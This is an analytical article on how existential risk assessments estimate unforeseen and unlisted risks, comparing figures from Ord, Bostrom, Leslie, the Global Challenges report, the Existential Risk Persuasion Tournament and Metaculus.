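# Estimates of unforeseen and unlisted risks in existential risk assessments

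## What is a residual category, and why would a list of catastrophes need one?

An existential risk assessment estimates how likely humanity is to lose its future within some period, often the next hundred years, and from what causes. Most assessors list the catastrophes they take seriously, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts, and give each a probability or at least a rank. A residual category covers every catastrophe not on the list. Some assessors give it a probability, which can be large. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gave unforeseen risks from human activity a 1 in 30 chance of destroying humanity's prospects within a century. Others mention the category without giving it a number, and many do not mention it at all.

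### Definitions

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Ord distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse (civilisation is lost for good) and unrecoverable dystopia (civilisation survives but stays stuck in a terrible form). The loss must be permanent. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, which would be horrible but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys definitions based on a loss of potential and others based on a loss of expected value. An event that leaves recovery possible but very unlikely might count as an existential catastrophe under one kind of definition but not the other.

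The contents of the residual category depend on how an assessment defines existential catastrophe. If only extinction counts, the category covers unlisted ways for everyone to die. A definition that includes collapse and dystopia adds unlisted ways for survivors to become trapped in those conditions. Two assessors' figures for the category therefore can't be compared without knowing which definition each used.

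Natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, do not depend on anything people do, while anthropogenic risks come from human activity. The distinction matters for estimating dangers that nobody has named. Humanity has survived natural risks for some 200,000 years, as Ord noted in a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*. If natural causes, known and unknown, had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving those 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The total natural risk, including the unnamed part, is therefore probably far below 1% per century. Bostrom cautions that survival may be weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody is around to observe the planets where a catastrophe left no survivors, but it is still some evidence. Technologies that are a few decades old, or do not exist yet, have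 no comparable record, which is why the dispute over residual categories is mostly about anthropogenic risk.

The probabilities are subjective, meaning that each is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a person is, given their evidence. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts it as a genuine existential risk of its day because people could not yet rule it out and had to decide on the knowledge they had. A residual category can only have a subjective probability, because it has no past frequency to count and nobody can calculate the chance of a mechanism that nobody has described.

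### Why the total needs a last line

Suppose an assessor names three dangers for the coming century and then stops to think about the rest. The figures are invented.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Probability this century |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% |
| Everything else | ? |

Bostrom describes the direct way of estimating humanity's prospects as giving each specific failure a probability, adding up the probabilities and subtracting the sum from one. The named risks add up to 6%, so this method gives humanity a 94% chance of getting through the century. That answer is right only if the risks do not overlap and the list is complete.

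Overlap matters because the chance that A or B happens equals the chance of A plus the chance of B, minus the chance that both happen. If the three dangers in the table were independent events, and more than one could strike in the same century, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99), or about 5.9%. This is close to the 6% found by adding the three risks, but the difference grows when the risks are large. Three independent risks of 40% each add up to an impossible 120%, while the chance of at least one is about 78%. An assessor can avoid the problem by assigning each catastrophe to a single cause, since humanity can lose its potential only once, but this requires a rule for catastrophes with several causes.

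If anything outside the table could cause an existential catastrophe, then 6% is a lower bound on the total risk and 94% is an upper bound on the chance of avoiding one. Leaving out the last line has the same effect on the sum as entering zero, which hardly anyone who thought about it would do. An assessor who enters 2% gets a total of 8%. Omission therefore makes a simple sum too low, and there is no reason to expect this error to cancel the overestimate caused by overlap.

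Someone who wants to know whether pandemics are a bigger danger than nuclear war can compare those two entries without a total. But omitting a residual category affects each risk's share as well as the total. AI accounts for half of all existential risk if only the three named risks are counted, but three eighths if 2% is added for everything else.

### What can be missing

People who say that a list is incomplete may mean quite different things, and the differences affect where the missing probability belongs.

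Unlisted risks are dangers that somebody has already described but that an assessment leaves out. Bostrom kept supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts off a list of sudden extinctions because they seemed too unlikely to cause a disaster on that scale. Eighteen years later, Ord gave supervolcanic eruptions their own entry. Whether a risk is unlisted therefore depends on the assessment, and sometimes on how much the assessor has read. Torres (2015), in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, imagines a man in Florida who ignores the news, goes for a drive and meets a hurricane that meteorologists had forecast. Similarly, a danger that an assessor has never heard of, but that a specialist has written about, counts as unlisted rather than unforeseen.

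An unforeseen risk is one that nobody has yet described, and it may already be possible today. Describing a current one would make it foreseen, so an example has to come from the past. Manufacturers sold certain gases for decades before chemists realised that they damaged the ozone layer. Ozone loss did not become an existential catastrophe, but it was an unforeseen risk, since its cause was in everyday use before anyone knew there was anything to worry about. Torres suggests a natural counterpart, an astronomical event so rare that no one has yet seen it.

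Other unforeseen risks need a technology that does not exist yet. A scientist who drew up a list in 1930 could hardly have included a pandemic from a genetically engineered virus, because genetic engineering was still decades away. The danger was nil in 1930, but not over the century that began that year. An estimate for the next hundred years therefore has to account for dangers that await an invention, although an estimate for next year can ignore them. Looking harder at the present world is also less likely to reveal these dangers, though people sometimes anticipate them. Writers were discussing superintelligent AI and self-replicating nanomachines long before anyone could build either.

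An omitted route is different again, because the catastrophe is on the list but one way of reaching it is missing. The AI line in the table could have come from a stepwise model, which multiplies the conditional probabilities of the steps leading to a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds a superintelligent AI this century, a 20% chance that such an AI would have goals its makers did not intend, and a 30% chance that an AI with such goals would gain the power to act on them disastrously. The product is 3%. But a superintelligence could also do just what its makers want, and the makers could be a small group who want a permanent tyranny. Bostrom treats this case separately from faulty goals, and the chain leaves it out. If that route adds 1 percentage point, the assessor should raise the AI line to 4% and leave the line for everything else unchanged.

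Torres divides the subject differently, grouping together the unintended consequences of technology, undiscovered natural phenomena, threats from technologies that nobody has thought of, and combinations of familiar dangers. In one of these combinations, a severe loss of species has already weakened the global ecosystem when India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war. The war kills 2 billion people and pushes the ecosystem past a threshold, bringing the total to 6 billion deaths. If a sequence like that ended in an existential catastrophe, it would fit best under omitted routes, since both dangers are familiar and only the way they combine is new.

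Torres also argues that humans may never be able to understand some dangers, just as a dog cannot understand nuclear weapons, and that everyone should therefore raise their estimate of the probability of annihilation, whatever it is. This conclusion seems hasty. It is good advice for an assessor who has left the residual category at zero, but one who has already allowed for unknown dangers would need a reason to think the allowance is too small, and the limits of human understanding do not provide one.

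### Leslie and Bostrom

The catch-all entry is older than any of the well-known estimates for it. In 1996, John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, published *The End of the World*, a book on the risk of human extinction. The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced Leslie's list of dangers in his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). The list opens with seven well-recognised dangers, from nuclear war to disease, followed by two groups of dangers that people often fail to recognise, one natural and one manmade. Both groups end with "something-we-know-not-what". In the book, Leslie wrote that the manmade version might well be a severe risk and that, like the Antarctic ozone hole, it would be a nasty surprise caused by technological advances.

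Leslie did not say how severe these risks were, and gave figures only for the risk as a whole. In *The end is nigh*, an article published the month before the book, Leslie (1996) put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 5% on a first look at the dangers. Leslie then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which reasons from the place of people now alive in the order of all human births. The book gave a slightly higher chance of survival, "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Leslie declined to calculate a total from the separate risks, arguing that it could not exceed 100%. Bracewell objected in the Times Higher Education review that actuaries routinely combine competing risks of death. He was right about the method, since properly combined probabilities never exceed 100%. But the method requires a probability for each cause, and two of Leslie's causes had none.

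Bostrom took up the idea six years later and argued for it more directly: "We need a catch-all category." Bostrom reasoned that it would be foolish to be confident that people had already thought of every significant risk, since future science and technology might well reveal new ways of destroying the world. Bostrom sorted existential risks into sudden extinctions ("bangs"), permanent failures to reach a more advanced, "posthuman" stage ("crunches"), posthuman futures that realise only a very small part of what would be desirable ("shrieks"), and slow losses of everything people value ("whimpers"). All four categories include an entry for something unforeseen.

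Bostrom gave no probability for any of these entries, but he ranked the bangs roughly from most to least probable, more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. "Something unforeseen" came seventh of eleven, below nuclear holocaust and badly programmed superintelligence and above natural disease and asteroid impact. He thought any figure under 25% for all existential risks together would be misguided, but he did not say how much of that risk was unforeseen.

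Bostrom's catch-all is also narrower than a full residual category. It excludes supervolcanoes and supernovae because people have foreseen them, so a total of the listed bangs would leave them out. The catch-all also overlaps with Bostrom's separate entry for physics disasters. The main reason given there for worrying is that physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so there may be undiscovered dangers more realistic than the known ones. An accelerator accident of a kind not yet known could therefore go under physics or under the unforeseen, and might be counted twice. Leslie's list likewise has small residual categories inside named ones, for "other massive astronomical explosions" and for disaster from "some other branch of technology".

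Neither philosopher explained why the number was missing. Bostrom could not have derived one from his argument. If nobody can be confident that the list is complete, it follows only that the probability of an unlisted catastrophe is greater than zero. Ranking the category seventh was a judgement about the size of that probability, and Bostrom gave no separate argument for it.

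## What numbers have been given for unforeseen risks, and how were they reached?

Only two assessments seem to have given a probability for unforeseen risks, which Leslie and Bostrom listed without one. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, gives "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation or human life within a century. Ord's estimate is 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. Both numbers are judgements rather than calculations, though Ord explains his at greater length.

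### Ord's table

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives a table of his estimates of the chance that a given cause will bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
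| Nuclear war, climate change, and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord splits the residual category into two lines. One, "other anthropogenic risks," covers five unlisted risks: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, contamination by microbes from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. Ord gives these a combined 1 in 50 chance of causing existential catastrophe, an average of 1 in 250 each, so he must think at least one is four or more times as dangerous as nuclear war, though he does not say which.

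The estimate for "unforeseen" risks is tied with the one for engineered pandemics as the second highest, and is about 33 times the estimate for nuclear war. It is about a fifth of the stated total of 1 in 6, although the individual estimates add up to slightly more than that.

Ord wrote in the table's caption that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which gives a range of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for unforeseen risks. Using the same factor for every risk is odd. Astronomers can count large asteroids and plot their orbits, but nobody can count unforeseen dangers, so the margin of error ought to be much wider for unforeseen risks. Ord may well agree, since he said in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his figures for big, uncertain risks are the ones that a little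 new evidence could change the most.

In the same interview, Ord said he used the table to keep his own subjective estimates separate from the scientific figures in the rest of the book. He thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and call them only "serious" or "severe", because readers could not tell whether he meant one in a million or something far higher. He did not expect the book's arguments to compel anyone to accept his numbers.

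The numbers are also based on the assumption that people will respond to growing dangers. Ord's total would be about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly ignored them, but he expects future efforts to halve it to about 1 in 6. He published the lower figure because a probability ordinarily means a best guess about what will actually happen, and because "business as usual" was hard to define.

This assumption is harder to defend for unforeseen risks than for the others in the table. Ord expects people to respond to AI and engineered pandemics because the power of both technologies will become impossible to ignore as they mature, and because near misses will alert people to the danger. A danger that nobody has described may give no warning, or a warning that nobody recognises. Ord's business-as-usual figure for unforeseen risk would be about 1 in 15 if the response halved it along with everything else,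 and 1 in 30 if the response had no effect on it. Ord did not break the total down, so it is unclear which he had in mind.

### Why 1 in 30?

Wiblin asked Ord how he had come up with the number. Ord called it "very unclear" and split the question into why the figure is not lower and why it is not higher.

Ord answered the first part by pointing out that people discovered many of today's greatest risks only recently. Naming the major risks of the coming century would have been very difficult 50 or 100 years ago, and he said that those who tried had not done well. The book illustrates this with an imaginary list from 1930. He concluded that people should not attribute nearly all of the risk to the dangers they can currently see.

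Ord says that a list of risks made a century ago would have missed most of what he now considers the greatest risks. This supports a substantial allowance for unforeseen risks, but it does not lead to his figure of 1 in 30. If today's list were equally incomplete, unforeseen risks should make up more than half of the total risk, but Ord gives them a fifth. He needs another reason for the lower figure, and he admitted to having "less ability to defend in that direction".

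Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that the time limit might explain it. Over a million years, the most likely cause of catastrophe would probably be something unknown, but a century is short. Ord thought that could be right. The time limit explains less than it seems to, because the imaginary scientists of 1930 also consider only a century and still miss most of the dangers. A short period lowers the probability of an unforeseen catastrophe because it leaves less time for new inventions, but it gives no reason to think that today's list is more complete than theirs.

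Ord himself suggested that humanity has a decent chance of managing its risks well enough within the century that risk from every cause starts to fall, including causes nobody can name, though he added that he might be wrong. Even if he is right, better institutions and more caution would also reduce the named risks, so his suggestion could justify a low number for unforeseen risks but hardly a low share of the total.

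Robert Wiblin's suggestion bears on the share. He said that the AI line covers computers, the pandemic line covers the life sciences and the nuclear line covers physics, and asked what was left. But Ord's lines are much narrower than those fields. A biological disaster other than a pandemic would fall outside the pandemic line, a physical disaster unrelated to nuclear war would fall outside the nuclear line, and chemistry has no line. Ord did not take up the suggestion.

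Earlier in the conversation, they had discussed Ord's view that uncertainty usually makes a risk more worrying. He reasons that humanity's long survival is evidence that natural risks are low, but there is no such record for new technologies. Koehler and Wiblin objected that, by this reasoning, everyone should worry most about dangers nobody has thought of, because those are the most uncertain.

Ord conceded that the objection deserved exploring, but said his worry about AI does not come from uncertainty alone. It rests on particular arguments, such as that humans control their future because of their intellectual abilities and could lose that control to something more intelligent. Without such arguments, he said, he would be much less concerned. This is a fair defence of his AI estimate, but his estimate for unforeseen risks has little support. No argument about a mechanism is possible for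 those risks, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the record of past oversights. Someone could accept everything Ord told Wiblin and colleagues and still put unforeseen risks at 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

### "Unknown consequences" at 0.1%

The Global Challenges report covers twelve risks. Pamlin and Armstrong group one of them, unknown consequences, with three emerging technologies: synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI. They say the category combines risks that each look extremely unlikely but may together be significant. Their examples include a super-pollutant that makes the human race sterile; a black hole, created by the Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator near Geneva), that swallows the Earth; computer games so addictive that large populations die rather than stop playing; experiments that raise animals to human intelligence; and signals to extraterrestrials that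 attract deadly attention.

Somebody has already described each of these risks, so they are unlisted rather than unforeseen. Only the last question in the series concerns unforeseen risks, those that nobody can yet conceive of. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% covers both kinds, and they give no separate figure for either.

They give two reasons for taking the category seriously. The first is that many of today's risks would have sounded ridiculous to people in the past, so a danger that sounds ridiculous now may still be real. They support the second, that experts can be wrong, with a paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When experts call a disaster almost impossible, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that their theory is mistaken.

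As an invented example, suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Their theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of destruction is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error then contributes a risk of 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the calculated risk. Pamlin and Armstrong add that a reassuring conclusion is more reliable when many independent theories and arguments support it.

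The argument works well for black holes and accelerators, where there is an expert calculation to doubt, but it does not help with dangers that no expert has considered. Neither reason leads to a numerical estimate.

The number appears in a later chapter, where Pamlin and Armstrong say that there are no data and that the only available estimates are experts' best guesses. Their endnote cites a single source, a 2008 survey by Bostrom and Sandberg. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates lists the survey's figures for eight named causes, from superintelligent AI to nuclear terrorism, and for the overall risk of extinction, but none for unforeseen risks. It is therefore unclear how Pamlin and Armstrong got from the survey to 0.1%. They mention that the apparent absence of alien civilisations might put a limit on the total risk, and so on the unknown part of it, but they do not appear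 to have used this for their figure.

They call their estimates placeholders and warn that some could change by orders of magnitude. They published them anyway because they suspected that the lack of estimates was one reason so few people took an interest in these risks.

Pamlin and Armstrong give two figures for unknown consequences. The first, 0.1%, is the chance of what they call an "infinite impact", in which all human life ends or civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. The second, 5%, is the chance of an event that crosses the "infinite threshold", meaning that it could set off a chain leading first to the collapse of civilisation and later to an infinite impact. Their rough benchmark for the threshold is two billion people dead or suffering. Only the 0.1% is comparable with an estimate of existential catastrophe.

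If every permanent ruin begins with a disaster crossing the threshold, the two figures imply that about 1 in 50 unknown disasters that cross it would end in permanent ruin. Only AI has a higher proportion. For nuclear war, with figures of 5% and 0.005%, the proportion is 1 in 1,000. Pamlin and Armstrong thus treat an unknown disaster as twenty times more likely than a nuclear war to become permanent once it has crossed the threshold. They do not explain this difference, and it is hard to see what could justify it.

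### Comparing the two figures

Ord's 1 in 30 is about 33 times the Global Challenges figure, which is far below even the bottom of his factor-of-three range. Definitions could explain some of the gap, since Ord also counts unrecoverable dystopias in which civilisation never collapses. But the gap would be larger if both categories covered the same risks. Ord puts aliens and radical experiments under "other" risks, whereas Pamlin and Armstrong include them among unknown consequences. Moving them to his unforeseen risks would raise Ord's figure to between 3.3% and 5.3%, depending on how much of his "other" line they account for, which is 33 to 53 times the Global Challenges figure.

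The two assessments also disagree about most of the dangers they both name.

| Cause | Ord | Global Challenges | Ord's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen risks or unknown consequences | 3.3% | 0.1% | 33 |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% | about 330 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.01% | 0.00003% | about 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% | 20 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01% (over 200 years) | 10 |
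| Asteroid impact | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 0.8 |

For AI, Pamlin and Armstrong give only a range, from 0 to 10%, and Ord's figure is at the top of it. The estimates for asteroids match closely, as expected for the risk with the best data. Ord's estimates for the other risks are higher by a factor of ten or more, so his disagreement with Pamlin and Armstrong about unforeseen risks is not unusual.

The assessments are quite close on how unforeseen risks compare with nuclear war. Ord estimates that unforeseen risks are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and Pamlin and Armstrong estimate that they are 20 times as likely. The assessments differ more on how unforeseen risks compare with biological ones. Ord rates unforeseen risks as likely as engineered pandemics to cause such a catastrophe, while Pamlin and Armstrong rate them ten times as likely as synthetic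 biology. The similar ratios to nuclear war might mean that assessors set their figure for unforeseen risks in proportion to their general level of concern, but two cases are too few to tell, and the ratios to biological risks do not show the same pattern.

The estimates are also not independent. Armstrong and Ord were both research fellows at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford when the 2015 report came out, and Ord is among the contributors thanked in it. Agreement between them would therefore have been weak evidence that either was right. Their estimates differ more than thirtyfold, even though they worked together and had read much of the same literature.

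### How rare these estimates are

Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard surveyed published estimates of existential risk in 2018 and found only one for unknown risks, the Global Challenges figure. Aird's database, last updated in May 2020, has estimates of total risk from eleven sources and estimates of AI risk from nine, but for unforeseen risks it has only Ord's figure and the Global Challenges one. It records the Global Challenges figure as 0.5% instead of 0.1%, an error that matters more because there are so few other estimates to compare it with. Aird had not read the Global Challenges report closely and noted that the estimate also appeared in a survey by Beard and colleagues, so the error may have come from there.

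Critics of Ord's table have tended to focus on its other estimates. Fodor (2020) observed that most of the risk Ord does not attribute to AI or engineered pandemics comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, but then examined only AI and pandemics. Aird records Fodor's own estimates as 0.05% for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and 0.0002% for extinction from engineered pandemics, though Fodor warned against taking either very seriously. If these figures replaced Ord's and the rest of the table stayed the same, the unforeseen and other categories would make up more than nine tenths of all existential risk. Anyone as sceptical as Fodor would presumably want to lower those estimates too, but arguments about how AI or a virus might fail to destroy humanity don't show by how much.

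Ord has not revisited his estimate for unforeseen risks. His 2024 lecture *The Precipice Revisited* covered changes in what he called four of the biggest risks: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. His table had put the first two at 1 in 1,000 each, far below his estimate for unforeseen risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were heading for a lower path than the worst projections and partly because scientists had narrowed the range for how much warming a given amount of carbon causes. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He may have left out unforeseen risks because there is nothing like emissions or arsenals to measure for them. No newer figure for them seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, from Ord or anyone else.

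## Can the unforeseen share be inferred from estimates of total risk?

Few people have put a number on unforeseen risk, but many have estimated the total risk of a global catastrophe. Anyone who estimates both the total and the probability of each named cause has in principle also given a figure for everything else. If a forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 5%, with 3% for AI and 1% for pandemics, the remaining 1% must come from causes the forecaster has not named.

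This subtraction is valid only if one person supplies all the figures, uses the same definition of catastrophe throughout and assigns each catastrophe to a single cause. It also cannot separate unforeseen risks from unlisted ones. If the forecaster did not list climate change, for example, the 1% includes the risk from it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known set of suitable answers comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about the next year or two) and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize,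 so for distant dates the institute rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers well.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that the total risk was a separate question, not a sum of the answers on individual causes. Those answers can therefore be subtracted from the total. The table combines Hadshar's figures with the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the experts' nuclear figures from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the experts' totals from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. All are median forecasts for 2100.

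| Cause | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Domain experts, catastrophe | Domain experts, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 1.8% | 0.012% | 3.85% | 1.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | not included | not included |
| **Sum of named causes** | 7.98% | 0.47% | 23.85% | 4.56% |
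| **Stated total** | 9.05% | 1% | 20% | 6% |
| **Gap (percentage points)** | 1.07 | 0.53 | −3.85 | 1.44 |

The superforecasters' answers on catastrophe look sensible. They leave 1.07 percentage points, or 12% of the total, for everything else, including climate change, nanotechnology, conventional war and anything unforeseen.

Their answers on extinction are stranger, since more than half of the total risk falls outside the named causes. The forecasts for 2050 are harder still to believe. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by that date was 0.3% in total, but only 0.03% from AI, 0.01% from nuclear weapons and 0.0014% from natural causes other than pathogens. The institute did not ask about pathogens for 2050, but even if all of the 0.012% risk forecast for them by 2100 fell before 2050, over four fifths of the total would have no named cause. A superforecaster who believed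 this would have been far more worried about unnamed causes than about AI, nuclear war and pandemics combined.

Subtracting the domain experts' named risks from their total gives a negative risk from everything else, which is impossible, because the named risks add up to more than the total. Adding a figure for other natural causes would widen the discrepancy. Even if the named risks were independent, so that two catastrophes could happen in the same century, the chance of at least one would be about 22%, still above the stated 20%.

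The experts' figures also come from different groups. The AI figure is the median for about 30 AI experts, the nuclear figure is the median for 13 nuclear experts, and the pathogen figure is the median for only seven biorisk experts. These seven answered a separate survey after the tournament because the institute did not want teams discussing how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The total is the median for all domain experts, so there is no reason to expect the separate figures to add up to it.

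### Why medians cannot be subtracted

Even when the same people answer every question, their median estimates for individual risks may not add up to their median estimate for total risk. In an invented example, three forecasters are certain that only nuclear war or a pandemic could cause a catastrophe, and that the two will not both happen.

| | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
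| Forecaster A | 6% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Forecaster B | 1% | 6% | 0% | 7% |
| Forecaster C | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| **Median** | 1% | 1% | 0% | 7% |

Each forecaster's estimates for nuclear war and pandemics add up to their estimate of total risk, so all three give everything else a probability of zero. Yet subtracting the two medians from the median total leaves 7 − 1 − 1 = 5% for everything else. If forecaster C raises both named risks to 6%, the medians for both risks also rise to 6%, while the median total stays at 7%. Subtraction then leaves 7 − 6 − 6 = −5%, though all three forecasters still give everything else zero.

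The error would disappear if the same forecaster had the middle answer on every question. The tournament was probably closer to this than the example is, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. But Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that the 95th percentile of individual forecasts of annual extinction risk was about 68,000 times the 5th percentile, even excluding forecasts of exactly zero. When a minority of answers are far above the rest, the median total will usually be larger than the sum of the medians, so the gap will overstate the residual risk.

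Averages don't have this problem. If everyone answers every question, the average total minus the averages for the named causes equals the average of the forecasters' own gaps. Grilo's figures allow a comparison of the two methods for superforecasters and experts together. AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than pathogens account for half of annual extinction risk by the medians and about nine tenths by the averages. The gap, which here includes pathogens, is therefore either half of the risk or about a tenth of it, depending on the method, although almost exactly the same people answered the same questions.

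The lower figure is not necessarily better. A few very high answers strongly affect an average, and the highest answer for extinction, 4.04% a year, contributes more to the average total than the size of the gap.

The proper calculation would subtract each forecaster's estimates for named risks from the same forecaster's total and look at the spread of the results. Nobody seems to have published this calculation. Grilo reports that five of the 157 respondents, all superforecasters, put the total risk of extinction at exactly zero, which implies zero for unforeseen extinction risks too. Grilo supposes that they meant an astronomically low risk, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive.

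Individual answers could still overlap. Some teams imagined an AI that kills people with a pathogen or starts a nuclear war, and a forecaster could reasonably count the same disaster under two causes. Double counting makes the named part too large and the gap too small. Unpacking has the same effect, because people usually give a category a higher total when they judge its parts separately.

The form of a question may matter even more. In a public survey the institute ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought tournament participants would be less affected, since the superforecasters were used to probabilities and most of the experts had already thought about the risks. That seems right, but even a much weaker effect could produce a gap of half a percentage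 point. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

### How accurate were these forecasters?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

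These results do not show whether the gap is too large or too small, because a forecaster who raised the risk from AI would presumably raise the total as well, and the gap might not change. The results do make it harder to trust the same forecasters on technologies that do not exist yet, since they underestimated AI even though it already had published benchmarks and a visible trend.

The results also don't settle whether to use the superforecasters' total of 1% for extinction or the experts' 6%. The two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions overall, and the institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Karger,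 Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. That limit would apply to an unforeseen catastrophe, which would be both rare and unprecedented.

### The Oxford survey and Metaculus

Subtraction works no better on an older survey. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19%. The medians for individual causes were 5% each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, 4% for all wars, 2% for engineered pandemics, 1% for nuclear wars, 0.5% for nanotechnology accidents, and less than 0.1% each for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism.

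These add up to 17.6%, which leaves 1.4 percentage points for everything else. But nuclear wars are also wars, so the sum counts them twice. Removing the separate entry for nuclear wars raises the remainder to 2.4 points. Anyone who used nanotechnology weapons to exterminate humanity would probably be fighting a war too. If every war that could end humanity involved either nuclear or nanotechnology weapons, the entry for all wars would be redundant, and the remainder would be 5.4 points. The survey's answers are compatible with any of these remainders.

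Respondents could suggest their own risks, and several wrote in "other risks", some of them unknowable. Sandberg and Bostrom published no probability for these suggestions. The Global Challenges report cited this survey for its figure of 0.1% for unknown consequences. Even the smallest of the three gaps is 14 times as high, so the figure cannot have come from simply subtracting the medians.

The forecasting website Metaculus asks about the remaining risks directly, so no subtraction is needed. In its *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters estimate the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs by 2100, will be due to "other risks", meaning anything except AI, biotechnology, nuclear war, nanotechnology, climate change or geoengineering, and natural pandemics. A catastrophe here is a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. The combined answer of about 30 people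 was 20.6%, with a range from 10% to 25%. In a companion question, forecasters gave a 23.9% chance that such a catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more.

A conditional question like this gives the residual category's share of the risk, and multiplying that share by the total gives the category's probability. The method still mixes asteroids and other unlisted dangers with unforeseen ones. The result also depends heavily on how the forecasts are combined. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the developer of the question series, gives figures from September 2023 weighted towards forecasters with good track records. In these figures, other risks had a 1.52% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, which is 12% of the summed risk of catastrophe, and a 0.13% chance of causing near extinction, which is less than 4% of the summed risk of near extinction.

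The first share, for catastrophe, matches the 12% from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. This is probably a coincidence, because for extinction the residual category makes up more than half of the risk according to the tournament medians and less than 4% according to Metaculus.

One reader of the Metaculus figures tried the subtraction before the post included a line for other risks. The total and the named causes both seemed to come to about 14%, so the reader asked whether forecasters saw little room for an unknown catastrophe. Metaculus replied that the total forecast was actually higher than 14%, and that different people had answered each question. Another commenter pointed out that the named risks could overlap, since the world could suffer two catastrophes before 2100.

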